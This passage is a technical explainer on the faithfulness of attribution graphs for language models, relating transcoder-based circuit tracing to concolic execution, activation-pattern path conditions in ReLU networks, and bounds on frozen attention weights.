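The identity limits what a feature can do in one step, as Ameisen and colleagues show with addition. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number in a sum and another from the second. Its pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 then have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. If it fires for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't be a feature for "the sum is 5". The model needs an intermediate step. The graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku on "36+59" contains such a step, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. The argument assumes that the attention weights and denominators are the same for all four sums, which is plausible for short arithmetic prompts but can't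 be established from a single run.

### Same output, possibly a different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues state that matching the original model's activations doesn't guarantee that the local replacement model uses the same mechanisms. The worked example shows one way the two can differ. If we remove P, the frozen sum falls to 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. But without P the stream is (−4, 8), with a root mean square of about 6.3, so a feature reading the recomputed stream would get a pre-activation of about 1.9. With a threshold of 1.5, the graph predicts that T is off when it would be on.

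The transcoder can also learn a different mechanism from the model's, even for a simple problem. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, gives the example of a model that computes the absolute value of a number with two ReLU units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because their features can read from an early layer and write to later ones. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it in the next. A cross-layer feature can compute the final answer directly from the input and write it to the later layer's output, so the graph omits the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaces multi-step computations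 with sums of single-step ones and still matches the model's behavior. A longer write-up of the same work, which describes it as a one-week research sprint, reports that common sparsity penalties encourage this replacement. There is preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behavior in real language models too.

So the short path in the Copenhagen graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues note that in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features turn on a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. They write that if the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

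Error nodes keep the arithmetic exact, but they have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from tokens and features, so partial explanations count toward it. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the per-layer graph scored 0.37 and 0.78.

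Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognized the request.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the influence of a node is the total strength of all paths from it to the predicted tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. With N for the matrix of rescaled edges, the strengths over all path lengths are:

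```
N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I
```

They sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and leaves roughly one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary, chosen by hand to give graphs that a person can read. For one acronym prompt, they show the effect of the node threshold:

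| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

After pruning, a feature's incoming edges no longer sum to its pre-activation. In the worked example, the edges into T are 1.8, 1.6 and −0.4, with shares of 47%, 42% and 11%. If pruning drops the smallest, the remaining edges sum to 3.4, although T's pre-activation is 3.0. The influence calculation uses absolute values, so it measures how much a node matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score of the predicted token. Features that stayed off during the run are absent from the graph even before pruning.

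The published diagrams are smaller still, because researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes, such as "say a word starting with D", and leave out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as features that detect a math problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't compute scores for these diagrams.

### Open tools and later changes

In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship program released a library for making attribution graphs on models with public weights, along with a web interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The accompanying paper, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer*, a fork of the library, lists ready-made transcoders for models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Most of the listed models have only per-layer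 transcoders, so many graphs made with the library differ from the original construction in this respect, which matters for the Copenhagen example. The default pruning thresholds are still 80% and 98%, and the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes in a graph.

Making a graph now takes from a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Reading a graph takes longer, because grouping its features by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, as Patel, Zhang and Hu report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026). They gave the task to a language model, which cost about 5 cents for graphs with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for graphs with about 585. On 100 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model found a group for the intermediate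 state or country in 97 cases. The graphs with about 585 features came from a node threshold of 0.7, which had left only 27 nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, so the same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes depending on the model, the transcoder and the prompt.

Other work has extended the method or proposed different units for it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for cross-layer transcoders, which had taken a lot of computing resources to train. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that transcoder features can split a computation into very small pieces and describes a proposal to replace them with a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

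### Linearizing the original model directly

A transcoder isn't necessary for an exact linear account of one run. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, leaves the model's weights and outputs unchanged and freezes enough of the computation to make the rest linear. Besides the attention weights and normalization denominators, he freezes part of the MLP layers' activation functions. One such function, Swish, multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1:

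```
Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x)
```

At x = 2 the gate is about 0.881, and the output is 1.762. Treating 0.881 as a constant gives the linear function 0.881·x, which is exact at x = 2. CUTE similarly treats one factor of a product as a constant.

Doing this throughout the model gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. Golden reports this for several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions of these matrices correspond to words such as "bridge" and "most". The result has no intermediate features between input and output, though researchers can apply the same calculation layer by layer.

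The matrices are exact only for the input on which Golden computed them. He writes that they would be extremely different for an input a short distance away. He contrasts this with networks that use only ReLU units and no added constants, where similar inputs can share the same matrix.

The Swish example also shows that freezing is a weaker approximation than the Taylor approximation to which Ameisen and colleagues liken their local replacement model. A first-order Taylor approximation matches both a function's value and its slope at the chosen point, while the frozen function 0.881·x matches only the value. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by about 0.109 and the frozen version by 0.088, because the real gate opens further as x grows. Frozen attention weights and denominators also match only the value, since stop-gradients leave out the part of the slope that runs through them. So an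 account can be exact for a prompt and still give the wrong size for the effect of a very small change to it.

Exactness also doesn't determine a unique attribution. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs whose nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, without transcoders. Like Golden's method, it freezes attention and keeps the model's output unchanged, but it treats products differently. Suppose a layer multiplies 3 by 5, and both numbers depend on the prompt. Golden's method freezes one factor and credits all 15 to the other, while *ADAG* halves the gradient, which credits 7.5 to each. Both attributions add up to 15, so we can't determine from the run which is right.

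## Concolic execution applied directly to neural networks

Freezing the gate in Swish gives a linear formula that is exact at one input. A ReLU unit's gate is always 0 or 1 and changes only when the unit's input changes sign, so the linear formula is exact throughout a region of inputs, and we can write down the region's boundary. Because each ReLU unit acts as an if-statement, the execution path of a network made only of weighted sums and ReLU units is its activation pattern, the record of which units are on and which are off.

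### A network with two hidden units

This network has two inputs and two hidden units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 3)
y  = 2*h1 - h2
```

On the input (2, 0.5), x1 − x2 is 1.5, so h1 is on, and x1 + x2 − 3 is −0.5, so h2 is off. The output is y = 2 · 1.5 = 3. Following the same run symbolically gives y = 2·x1 − 2·x2, with the path condition x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 3 ≤ 0.

Both parts of the condition are linear inequalities. They would also be linear in a deeper network, because once we fix the states of the units in one layer, their outputs are linear in the inputs, and so are the next layer's tests. Nothing here requires concretization. Ignoring rounding in real hardware, the path condition is sound and complete, because an input satisfies it exactly when it turns h1 on and leaves h2 off.

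The input (1, 0.2) satisfies the condition, and the formula and the network both give 1.6. The input (3, 1) doesn't, because its sum is 4 and h2 comes on. The formula predicts 4, but the network's output is 2·2 − 1 = 3. The network has four paths, each with its own formula:

| h1 | h2 | Path condition | Formula for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | 2·x1 − 2·x2 |
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 3 | x1 − 3·x2 + 3 |
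| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 3 | 3 − x1 − x2 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 3 | 0 |

The error of 1 at (3, 1) is the output of h2, which the formula leaves out. A ReLU's output rises from zero at the boundary, so the formula's error grows gradually. At (2.1, 1), just past the boundary, the formula gives 2.2 and the true value is 2.1. An ordinary branch can change the result abruptly, as in King's power program, where raising y from 2 to 3 changes the result from x·x to x·x·x.

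A correct prediction from the formula doesn't prove that a new input follows the original path. The input (2, 3) follows a different path, where h1 is off and h2 is 2, so y is −2. The formula 2·x1 − 2·x2 also gives −2.

Two inputs on the same path have the same formula but can get different decisions. Suppose the network decides "yes" when y is above 1. The input (2, 0.5) gets a "yes". The input (1, 0.8) follows the same path, but its y is 0.4, so it gets a "no". To find the inputs that get a "yes" for the same reason as (2, 0.5), we have to add the condition 2·x1 − 2·x2 > 1 to the path condition.

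### Changed answers on an unchanged path

In *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in trained networks. Their tool, DeepCheck, translates a ReLU network into a program with one if-statement per unit, runs it on an input, and derives a linear formula for each output. Their main test used MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network computes a score for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest score.

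A pixel's coefficient in the formula for a score is a sum over all routes from that pixel to the score through units that are on. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it. An attribution graph's virtual weights come from the same kind of sum. Gopinath and colleagues note that the coefficient equals the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. In the small network above, the coefficients 2 and −2 are also the slopes of y at (2, 0.5). Unlike a Swish gate, a ReLU gate is constant within its region, so one gradient computation gives the path's whole formula except the constant.

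DeepCheck ranks the pixels by coefficient and then searches for an image with a different label. It makes one pixel symbolic and keeps the other 783 at their original values. It then gives a solver the path condition and the requirement that a different digit get the highest score. Any solution is an image with one changed pixel, the same activation pattern, and a different label. In the small network, if x2 stays at 0.5, the path allows x1 between 0.5 and 2.5 and a "no" requires x1 to be at most 1, so x1 = 0.8 is a solution.

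The MNIST network had four layers of ten units after its input, was trained on 60,000 images and was 92% accurate. Gopinath and colleagues tested ten images, one of each digit. Every image had at least one pixel that could change the label by itself without switching any unit on or off. The ten images had 126 such pixels in total, from one each for the digits 2, 3 and 6 to 47 for the digit 7.

They also tested pairs of pixels, but only among the 39 top-ranked pixels of each image, since each image has 306,936 possible pairs. About 2,800 of the 7,410 pairs they tried changed the label, and in 819 of those, neither pixel could change it alone. The sample and network are small, but one example is enough to show that a shared activation pattern doesn't guarantee a shared label.

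The best of three rankings multiplied each coefficient by the pixel's value, which is also how edges are computed in an attribution graph. Trying pixels in that order, DeepCheck needed at most 21 tries per image to find one that changed the label, compared with up to 516 when scanning from the top-left corner.

If the solver finds no solution, this proves that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels only among inputs with the same activation pattern. Gopinath and colleagues call it a proof of robustness to changes in those pixels, which is too broad because the solver must also satisfy the path condition. Suppose we keep x1 at 2 in the small network and vary x2. The path requires x2 to be at most 1 and a "no" requires x2 to be at least 1.5, so there is no solution. But the input (2, 1.5) turns h2 on, and the network outputs 2·0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a "no".

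Gopinath and colleagues also applied DeepCheck to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each word enters this network as a vector of 30 numbers, and the solver can choose any numbers, so its solution usually isn't the vector of a real word. They replaced each solved vector with that of the nearest real word and ran the network again. Changing "irritating" to "stupid" and "this" to "mode" in a negative review made the network classify it as positive. Other solutions stopped working after the replacement, partly because the real words changed the activation pattern, Gopinath and colleagues suggest.

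This difficulty would also affect path conditions for language models, because a large region of vectors may contain few real prompts besides the one that produced it.

### Searching for new activation patterns

DeepCheck stays on one path, whereas a concolic tester normally uses each path to find another. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe what they call the first concolic testing method for such networks. They treat an activation pattern, defined as a function that assigns true or false to every hidden neuron, as the counterpart of a program's execution path.

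Their tool, DeepConcolic, writes a pattern as a linear program, a set of linear constraints with a quantity to minimize. There is one equation for each neuron's weighted sum and one sign condition for each ReLU. To turn on a neuron that no test has turned on yet, the tool:

1. picks the existing test that comes closest to activating the neuron;
2. keeps the on-off states of all neurons in earlier layers;
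3. reverses the sign condition of the chosen neuron and leaves the rest of the network free;
4. asks the solver for the input nearest to the existing test.

DART similarly keeps the conditions before a branch and negates the one at the branch. In the small network, the nearest input to (2, 0.5) that turns h2 on is (2.25, 0.75), if we measure distance by the largest change to any one input.

Sun and colleagues measured progress by neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test turns on. Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% coverage on an MNIST network and 85.0% on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes. DeepXplore, an earlier tool, reached between 78% and 83% on the two networks, but it finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a 12-hour limit. About 13.9% of the MNIST tests and 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 tests were adversarial,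 meaning the network labeled them differently from a nearby image whose classification was known.

Neuron coverage is a weak measure of how many paths the tests have explored. The input (3, 1) turns on both units of the small network, so it gives full coverage after visiting only one of the four paths. Sun and colleagues chose measures of this kind because networks of practical size have too many activation patterns to cover them all. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

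Covering every activation pattern could still miss changes of label, because DeepCheck's images changed label without changing pattern. An ordinary program usually decides its result at a branch, so a search over paths finds both outcomes. The final comparison between scores in a ReLU network isn't part of any unit, so a tester has to add it to the search.

### Regions of the input space

The small network's four paths correspond to four regions of a plane, divided by the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 3. In a network with more inputs, the lines become flat surfaces in a space with one dimension per input. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers, because the formula the later test uses changes there.

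*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, for any activation function made of straight pieces, all inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Each neuron's input must lie between the two ends of one piece, so N hidden neurons give 2N linear inequalities. A ReLU's two pieces have only one end each, so N inequalities are enough. Because the region is convex, if two inputs share a pattern, every point on the straight line between them has that pattern too. For example, (2, 0.5) and (1, 0.2) share a pattern, so there is no need to test the points between them.

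A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ regions, since each unit is either on or off, and the actual number is usually smaller. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, because at least one of the eight on/off combinations is impossible. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports the first exact counts, for MNIST networks with only 22 hidden neurons, where the 2ⁿ limit is already about 4.2 million. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) reports that approximate counting can be orders of magnitude faster on networks with many regions.

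*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes exact methods that start in one linear region and move to its neighbors, then to their neighbors, until no new ones are left. The paper also gives results on how hard counting the regions is in general.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier work showing that deep ReLU networks can have exponentially more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. But the 2017 paper shows that a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one if there are more inputs than neurons.

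The number of boundaries between two inputs matters more than the total for carrying a formula from one to the other. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. That is far below the exponential limit, but a network with a million neurons could still have a great many boundaries between two ordinary inputs.

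Crossing one boundary switches only one unit on or off, so in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) expect neighboring regions to have similar formulas. They write each region's activation pattern as a string of ones and zeros, called a spline code, and count the positions in which two codes differ. In the small network, crossing x1 + x2 = 3 with h1 on changes one digit of the code and subtracts x1 + x2 − 3 from the formula. Black and colleagues propose that groups of nearby regions are the useful thing to interpret, and they tested three predictions on an image classifier, InceptionV1, and on versions of the language model GPT-2.

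"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" predicted that small regions of activation space would each have one meaning. Most groups of similar activations did, and grouping by spline codes alone also worked, although these record only whether each neuron is on or off. One group in GPT-2 small contained "http" and "https". The paper also found directions that kept their meaning across many regions, so an approximate explanation may hold well beyond the region where its formula is exact.

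They also predicted more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. After adjusting for distance, they found a small but statistically significant difference, which was larger in later layers and absent in an untrained network.

Multiplying a layer's activations by a larger and larger number eventually changes the classifier's answer, and Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that this happens where boundaries are dense. The evidence only partly supported this. Boundaries were dense when they scaled the activations down, but many changes of class happened when they scaled them up, where there were few boundaries. This fits DeepCheck's result, because a large enough movement within a single region can change the answer. Black and colleagues say they aren't sure whether polytopes add enough to justify the extra complexity.

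### Smooth functions and attention

Transformers contain smooth functions, such as the softmax in attention, which have no linear pieces. A concolic tool can still run a smooth function, but the branches then come from the code that computes it. *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (Yu, Chi and Chen, 2024) extends PyCT, a concolic tester for Python, to networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The paper's Python version of tanh branches on whether its argument is 0, at least 3, or at most −3.

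In their example, an input x starts at −0.8, so the argument, 1.028 + 0.1·x, is 0.948. Because the argument isn't 0, PyCT solves for the x that would make it 0, obtains x = −10.28 and runs the network again with that value. The predicted class doesn't change. The branch exists because a programmer handled 0 separately. Another implementation of the same network could have different branches, and therefore different path conditions.

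Hong and colleagues extended the use of PyCT to transformer image classifiers. They rewrote attention as plain Python loops over individual numbers so that PyCT can follow every step. Their softmax finds the largest score in each row by comparing scores one at a time, then subtracts it from every score in the row, applies the exponential function, and divides by the total.

PyCT records the comparisons as ordinary branches. The solver can't handle the exponential, so PyCT concretizes its argument. The attention weights therefore become constants in every later formula, as they are in an attribution graph.

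Their toy example has two positions, and the input at the first is a symbol v with the value 2. Apart from a shared factor of 1/√2, the attention scores are:

| Reading position | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 = 27 | 6v + 6 = 18 |
| 2 | 6v + 6 = 18 | 12 |

The first score is larger in both rows. To change this in the second row, PyCT solves 12 > 6v + 6 together with the condition that the first row stays as it was. One solution is v = −3. On that input, the real model's prediction changes from class 9 to class 8.

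The weights can vary widely within one path. Any v of at least 1 gives the same comparison outcomes as v = 2, but the weight that the second position gives to the first is about 0.986 at v = 2 and about 0.70 at v = 1.2. PyCT would still use 0.986 in its formulas at v = 1.2, because that value violates no recorded condition. The path condition fixes the order of the scores but not the weights, so a formula that uses the weights can be wrong even when the path condition holds.

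Hong and colleagues run the original model on every candidate and count only real changes of prediction. They allowed the tool to change one number out of the 3,072 that make up a CIFAR-10 image, and gave it 900 seconds per image. For comparison, they ran differential evolution, a search method that tries many inputs and sees only the model's outputs. The table shows on how many of 100 images each method changed the prediction:

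| Model | Parameters | Differential evolution | Concolic testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |

Choosing a good pixel doesn't explain the advantage, because putting random values into the pixel that the ranking selected changed the two-layer transformer's prediction in only 1–5% of cases. The conditions that PyCT collects evidently help the search, even with the attention weights copied from the run.

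The method is slow mainly because path conditions get long. To reach a branch late in the model, the solver must also satisfy every earlier condition on the path, and it slows down as the list grows. Hong and colleagues therefore rank branches by the estimated effect of the neurons involved on the prediction, and lower the rank of branches with long lists. With a limit of 1,800 seconds on the two-layer model, ranking by influence alone succeeded on 40 images, with a median list of 1,029 conditions. The best balance of influence and length succeeded on 60, with a median of 285.

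These transformers are far smaller than language models, and they classify images, so PyCT can adjust an input number smoothly. Hong and colleagues didn't separately measure how closely their Python version matches the original model. They also included images that the model had already misclassified, so a success means that the prediction changed, not necessarily from correct to wrong. PyCT fixes all but one number of the image, so each path condition it solves covers only images that differ in that number.

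## The path condition of an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid", and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* calls the frozen model "locally linear around that input". Neither gives a condition for where "local" ends. We can write that condition down from the way the graph is constructed, by asking what a second prompt would have to share with the first for each ingredient.

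Feature T in the worked example received input from features P and Q and from an error node. With the frozen quantities written as symbols again, its pre-activation is:

```
h_T = (6·a_P + 4·A·a_Q + e) / σ
```

Here a_P and a_Q are the activations of P and Q, A is the attention weight with which a head reads Q's position, e is the error node's contribution before normalization, and σ is the normalization denominator. On the original prompt A was 0.8, e was −4 and σ was 10. Substituting these numbers gives the formula that the graph contains:

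```
h_T = 0.6·a_P + 0.32·a_Q − 0.4
```

The second formula doesn't show that 0.32 includes an attention weight, or that both coefficients would change with the size of the residual stream.

### Feature thresholds are branches

Suppose T's threshold is 1.5. JumpReLU acts as an if-statement, and T was on in the original run, so the graph's equations apply only when 0.6·a_P + 0.32·a_Q > 1.9. For a feature that was off, the inequality is reversed. If we follow the active features back to the prompt, holding the frozen quantities constant, every condition becomes a linear inequality in the token vectors, like the conditions that Gopinath and colleagues collect from ReLU units.

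A branch outcome can stay the same while the input varies. For example, T is on at pre-activations of both 3.0 and 2.9. Negating a branch condition also gives a definite alternative computation. If we reverse T's inequality, we get the computation without T. Godefroid warns against negating the constraints that a tool adds for concretized values, because the result doesn't define another path. Negating a constraint on an attention weight has the same problem, because "A is not 0.8" allows every other weight and so doesn't describe a particular computation.

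The form of the branch depends on the transcoder's activation function. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* use ReLU, so the threshold is zero and a feature's output falls continuously to zero as it approaches the boundary. With JumpReLU, T's output drops abruptly from 1.5 to 0. Some transcoders use a Top-k rule, which keeps only the k strongest features at a position, so the condition compares features with each other. A feature can then switch off because another grew stronger, even if its own pre-activation did not change.

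For a ten-token prompt to the 18-layer model, the path condition includes about 100 million on/off branch outcomes, because each of the 10 million transcoder features could fire at each token position. With an average of 88 active features per token, about 880 of these outcomes are "on" and the rest are "off". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same arithmetic gives 300 million outcomes and 2,350 active features. After pruning, a published diagram for the 18-layer model would show roughly one branch outcome in a million, and none of the "off" ones.

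The omitted outcomes are sometimes the important ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are off. A second prompt with an invented name could have all the active features of the first and still violate the path condition, because a "can't answer" feature turns on. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from firing, meaning that removing a single active feature would turn them on. The inequalities for these features in the path condition hold by only a small margin.

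A researcher can easily check 100 million inequalities on a given prompt by running the model and the transcoder on it and comparing two lists of active features. Finding a new prompt that satisfies all the inequalities is much harder. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on small transformers, the solver's best results came with a median of 285 conditions.

Gopinath and colleagues note that when only part of the input varies, a ReLU condition can be dropped if none of the varying inputs affects that unit. In a language model, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so if two ten-token prompts differ only in the last token, nothing can differ at the first nine positions. The number of conditions then falls from 100 million to 10 million, of which about 88 concern active features.

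### The values that the graph copies

The attention weights, normalization denominators and error terms all depend on the prompt, and the graph contains only their values from one run. The table pairs each ingredient of the local replacement model with its counterpart in concolic execution.

| Ingredient | What determines it | Counterpart in a program |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on or off | Pre-activation and threshold | Outcome of a branch |
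| Number of tokens | The prompt | Number of times a loop runs |
| Attention weight | Queries and keys at several positions | Concretized value |
| Normalization denominator | The whole stream vector at a position | Concretized value |
| Error term | The MLP layer's input | Concretized result of an unknown function |
| Encoder, decoder and OV matrices | Training | Constants in the source code |

The error term is the closest match to the hash function in Godefroid's example, because the graph gives its value but no formula for computing it.

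Copied values can also make the branch conditions wrong. When we removed P from the worked example, T fell below its threshold with the frozen denominator but stayed above it with the true denominator. This is the same kind of error as the divergence in the hash example.

We can now state the full condition. The graph's equations hold on a second prompt with the same number of tokens if:

```
every feature that was on is on
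every feature that was off is off
every attention weight equals its recorded value
every denominator equals its recorded value
every error term equals its recorded value
```

The first two lines are branch conditions. The other three record concretization. Concolic tools usually omit this record, and published graphs omit it too.

Graphs are in one respect easier to repair than programs, because the researcher chose which operations to freeze and so has a short list of them in advance, whereas a concolic tool has to find every operation it can't reason about. The list can be longer for some architectures. *DifFRACT* traces circuits in image generators that rescale their internal vectors according to the current step of the generation process. In one of these models the rescaling also depends on a setting called the guidance scale, so the paper states that a graph holds for one step and one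 guidance scale. That statement is a small, explicit part of a path condition, and graphs for language models could include similar ones.

### Three ways to repair the copied part

**Pinning the inputs** is Godefroid's own repair, which added y = 42 in the hash example. In a transformer, each attention weight depends on the token vectors at all the positions the head could have read, so the weights at the last position depend on the whole prompt, and pinning fixes every token. The resulting condition is sound, but the only ten-token prompt that satisfies it is the original. Longer texts that begin with the same ten tokens also satisfy it, since later tokens can't affect earlier positions, but the model's computation on those ten tokens is the one the graph already describes.

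**Pinning the values** means requiring the copied quantities to come out the same, whatever the tokens are. In the hash example, the condition would be hash(y) = 567 instead of y = 42, which admits any other input with the same hash. This is the condition in the five lines above, and it is also sound. In a model with 18 layers, ten heads per layer and a stream of 1,000 numbers, a ten-token prompt gives each head 45 attention weights that can vary independently, because the weights with which a position reads must sum to 1. The condition then has 8,100 equations for the attention patterns, about 360 for the denominators (one before each attention layer and one before each MLP layer, at every position) and 180,000 for the error terms. The first token's weight is 1 on every prompt because it can read only from itself, but the other weights are real numbers that respond to nearly any change of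 wording, so a different prompt is very unlikely to reproduce them all.

**Bounding the values** gives up exactness. We allow each copied quantity to vary within a range and work out how much the graph's equations can then be wrong. For T, with P still active at 3 and Q at 5, suppose that on some other prompt:

- the attention weight A is between 0.7 and 0.9;
- the error contribution e is between −5 and −3;
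- the denominator σ is between 9 and 11.

The numerator, 18 + 20·A + e, is then between 27 and 33. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 2.45, and dividing the largest by the smallest gives 3.67. Both are above the threshold of 1.5, so T is certainly on, but its activation is only guaranteed to be within 0.67 of the graph's value of 3.0.

The calculation lets A, e and σ vary independently, each within its own range. In the model, all three derive from the same stream, so their real spread is probably narrower than the calculation allows. The guarantee is still correct, but it may exclude prompts on which the graph works well.

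Two of the three quantities, the denominator and the error term, are fairly simple to bound. If the denominator changes by at most 10%, the frozen formula differs from the true pre-activation by at most 10% of the true value. If the error vector at T's position shifts by a vector of length 1, T's pre-activation changes by at most the length of T's encoder vector divided by the denominator, 2.24/10 or about 0.22. The attention weights are harder to bound because softmax makes each weight depend on every score in its row.

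### A bound for one attention head

The derivation that follows is this reference's own. A head assigns a score s_j to each position j and gives it the weight

```
A_j = exp(s_j) / sum over k of exp(s_k)
```

Suppose that on a second prompt no score differs by more than d from its value in the original run. Then each exp(s_j) changes by a factor between exp(−d) and exp(d). The sum in the denominator also changes by a factor in that range, because every one of its terms does. In the worst case the numerator rises by exp(d) while the sum falls by exp(−d), so the new weight A'_j satisfies:

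```
exp(−2d) · A_j  ≤  A'_j  ≤  exp(2d) · A_j
```

No weight can therefore move by more than (exp(2d) − 1) · A_j. (The possible decrease, 1 − exp(−2d), is always smaller than the possible increase.) Write v_j for the value that the head reads at position j on the second prompt. The frozen formula uses the old weights and the model uses the new ones, and the difference between their outputs is at most:

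```
(exp(2d) − 1) · (sum over j of A_j · |v_j|)
```

If the values are vectors, |v_j| is the length of the vector and the result bounds the length of the difference. The factor exp(2d) − 1 is about 0.02 when d is 0.01, 0.22 when d is 0.1 and 1.7 when d is 0.5. Beyond a d of about 0.35, the allowed error is larger than the weighted size of the values the head was reading, so the bound gives very little information.

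Now take a head that reads from two positions with scores 2 and 0 and values 5 and 1. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 4.52. A feature reads this output directly and has a threshold of 4. We can change either a value or a score:

| Change | Weights | True output | Frozen formula | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 and 0.12 | 4.52 | 4.52 | on |
| First value from 5 to 6 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 5.40 | 5.40 | on |
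| First score from 2 to 1.5 | 0.82 and 0.18 | 4.27 | 4.52 | on |
| First score from 2 to 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 3.00 | 4.52 | off |

The frozen formula accounts exactly for the changed value but not for the changed scores. When the score is 1.5, the feature is on, as in the original run, so the branch condition holds, but the formula gives the wrong activation. When the score is 0, the branch goes the other way and the feature is off, but the formula still gives an activation of 4.52.

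The bound guarantees that the feature stays on if no score moves by more than d and (exp(2d) − 1) · 4.52 is at most 0.52. Here 4.52 is the sum of weight times absolute value, and 0.52 is how far the output is above the threshold. This allows a d of about 0.055. The true limit is about 0.45, roughly eight times larger, and is reached when the first score falls by that amount and the second rises by it.

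We can recover most of the difference by subtracting a constant c from every value. The weights sum to 1 on both prompts, so this lowers the true output and the frozen output equally, and we may replace |v_j| with |v_j − c| for any c. With c = 5, the first position drops out, the sum shrinks from 4.52 to 0.48, and the allowed d rises to 0.37. Only the differences between the values matter, because a head that reads the same value everywhere gives the same output however it distributes its weights.

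The bound can be refined a second time because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Lowering the first score by 2 has the same effect as lowering it by 1 and raising the second by 1, so d can be 1 instead of 2 in the last row of the table. The refined bound on the change is then 3.05, and the actual change is 1.52.

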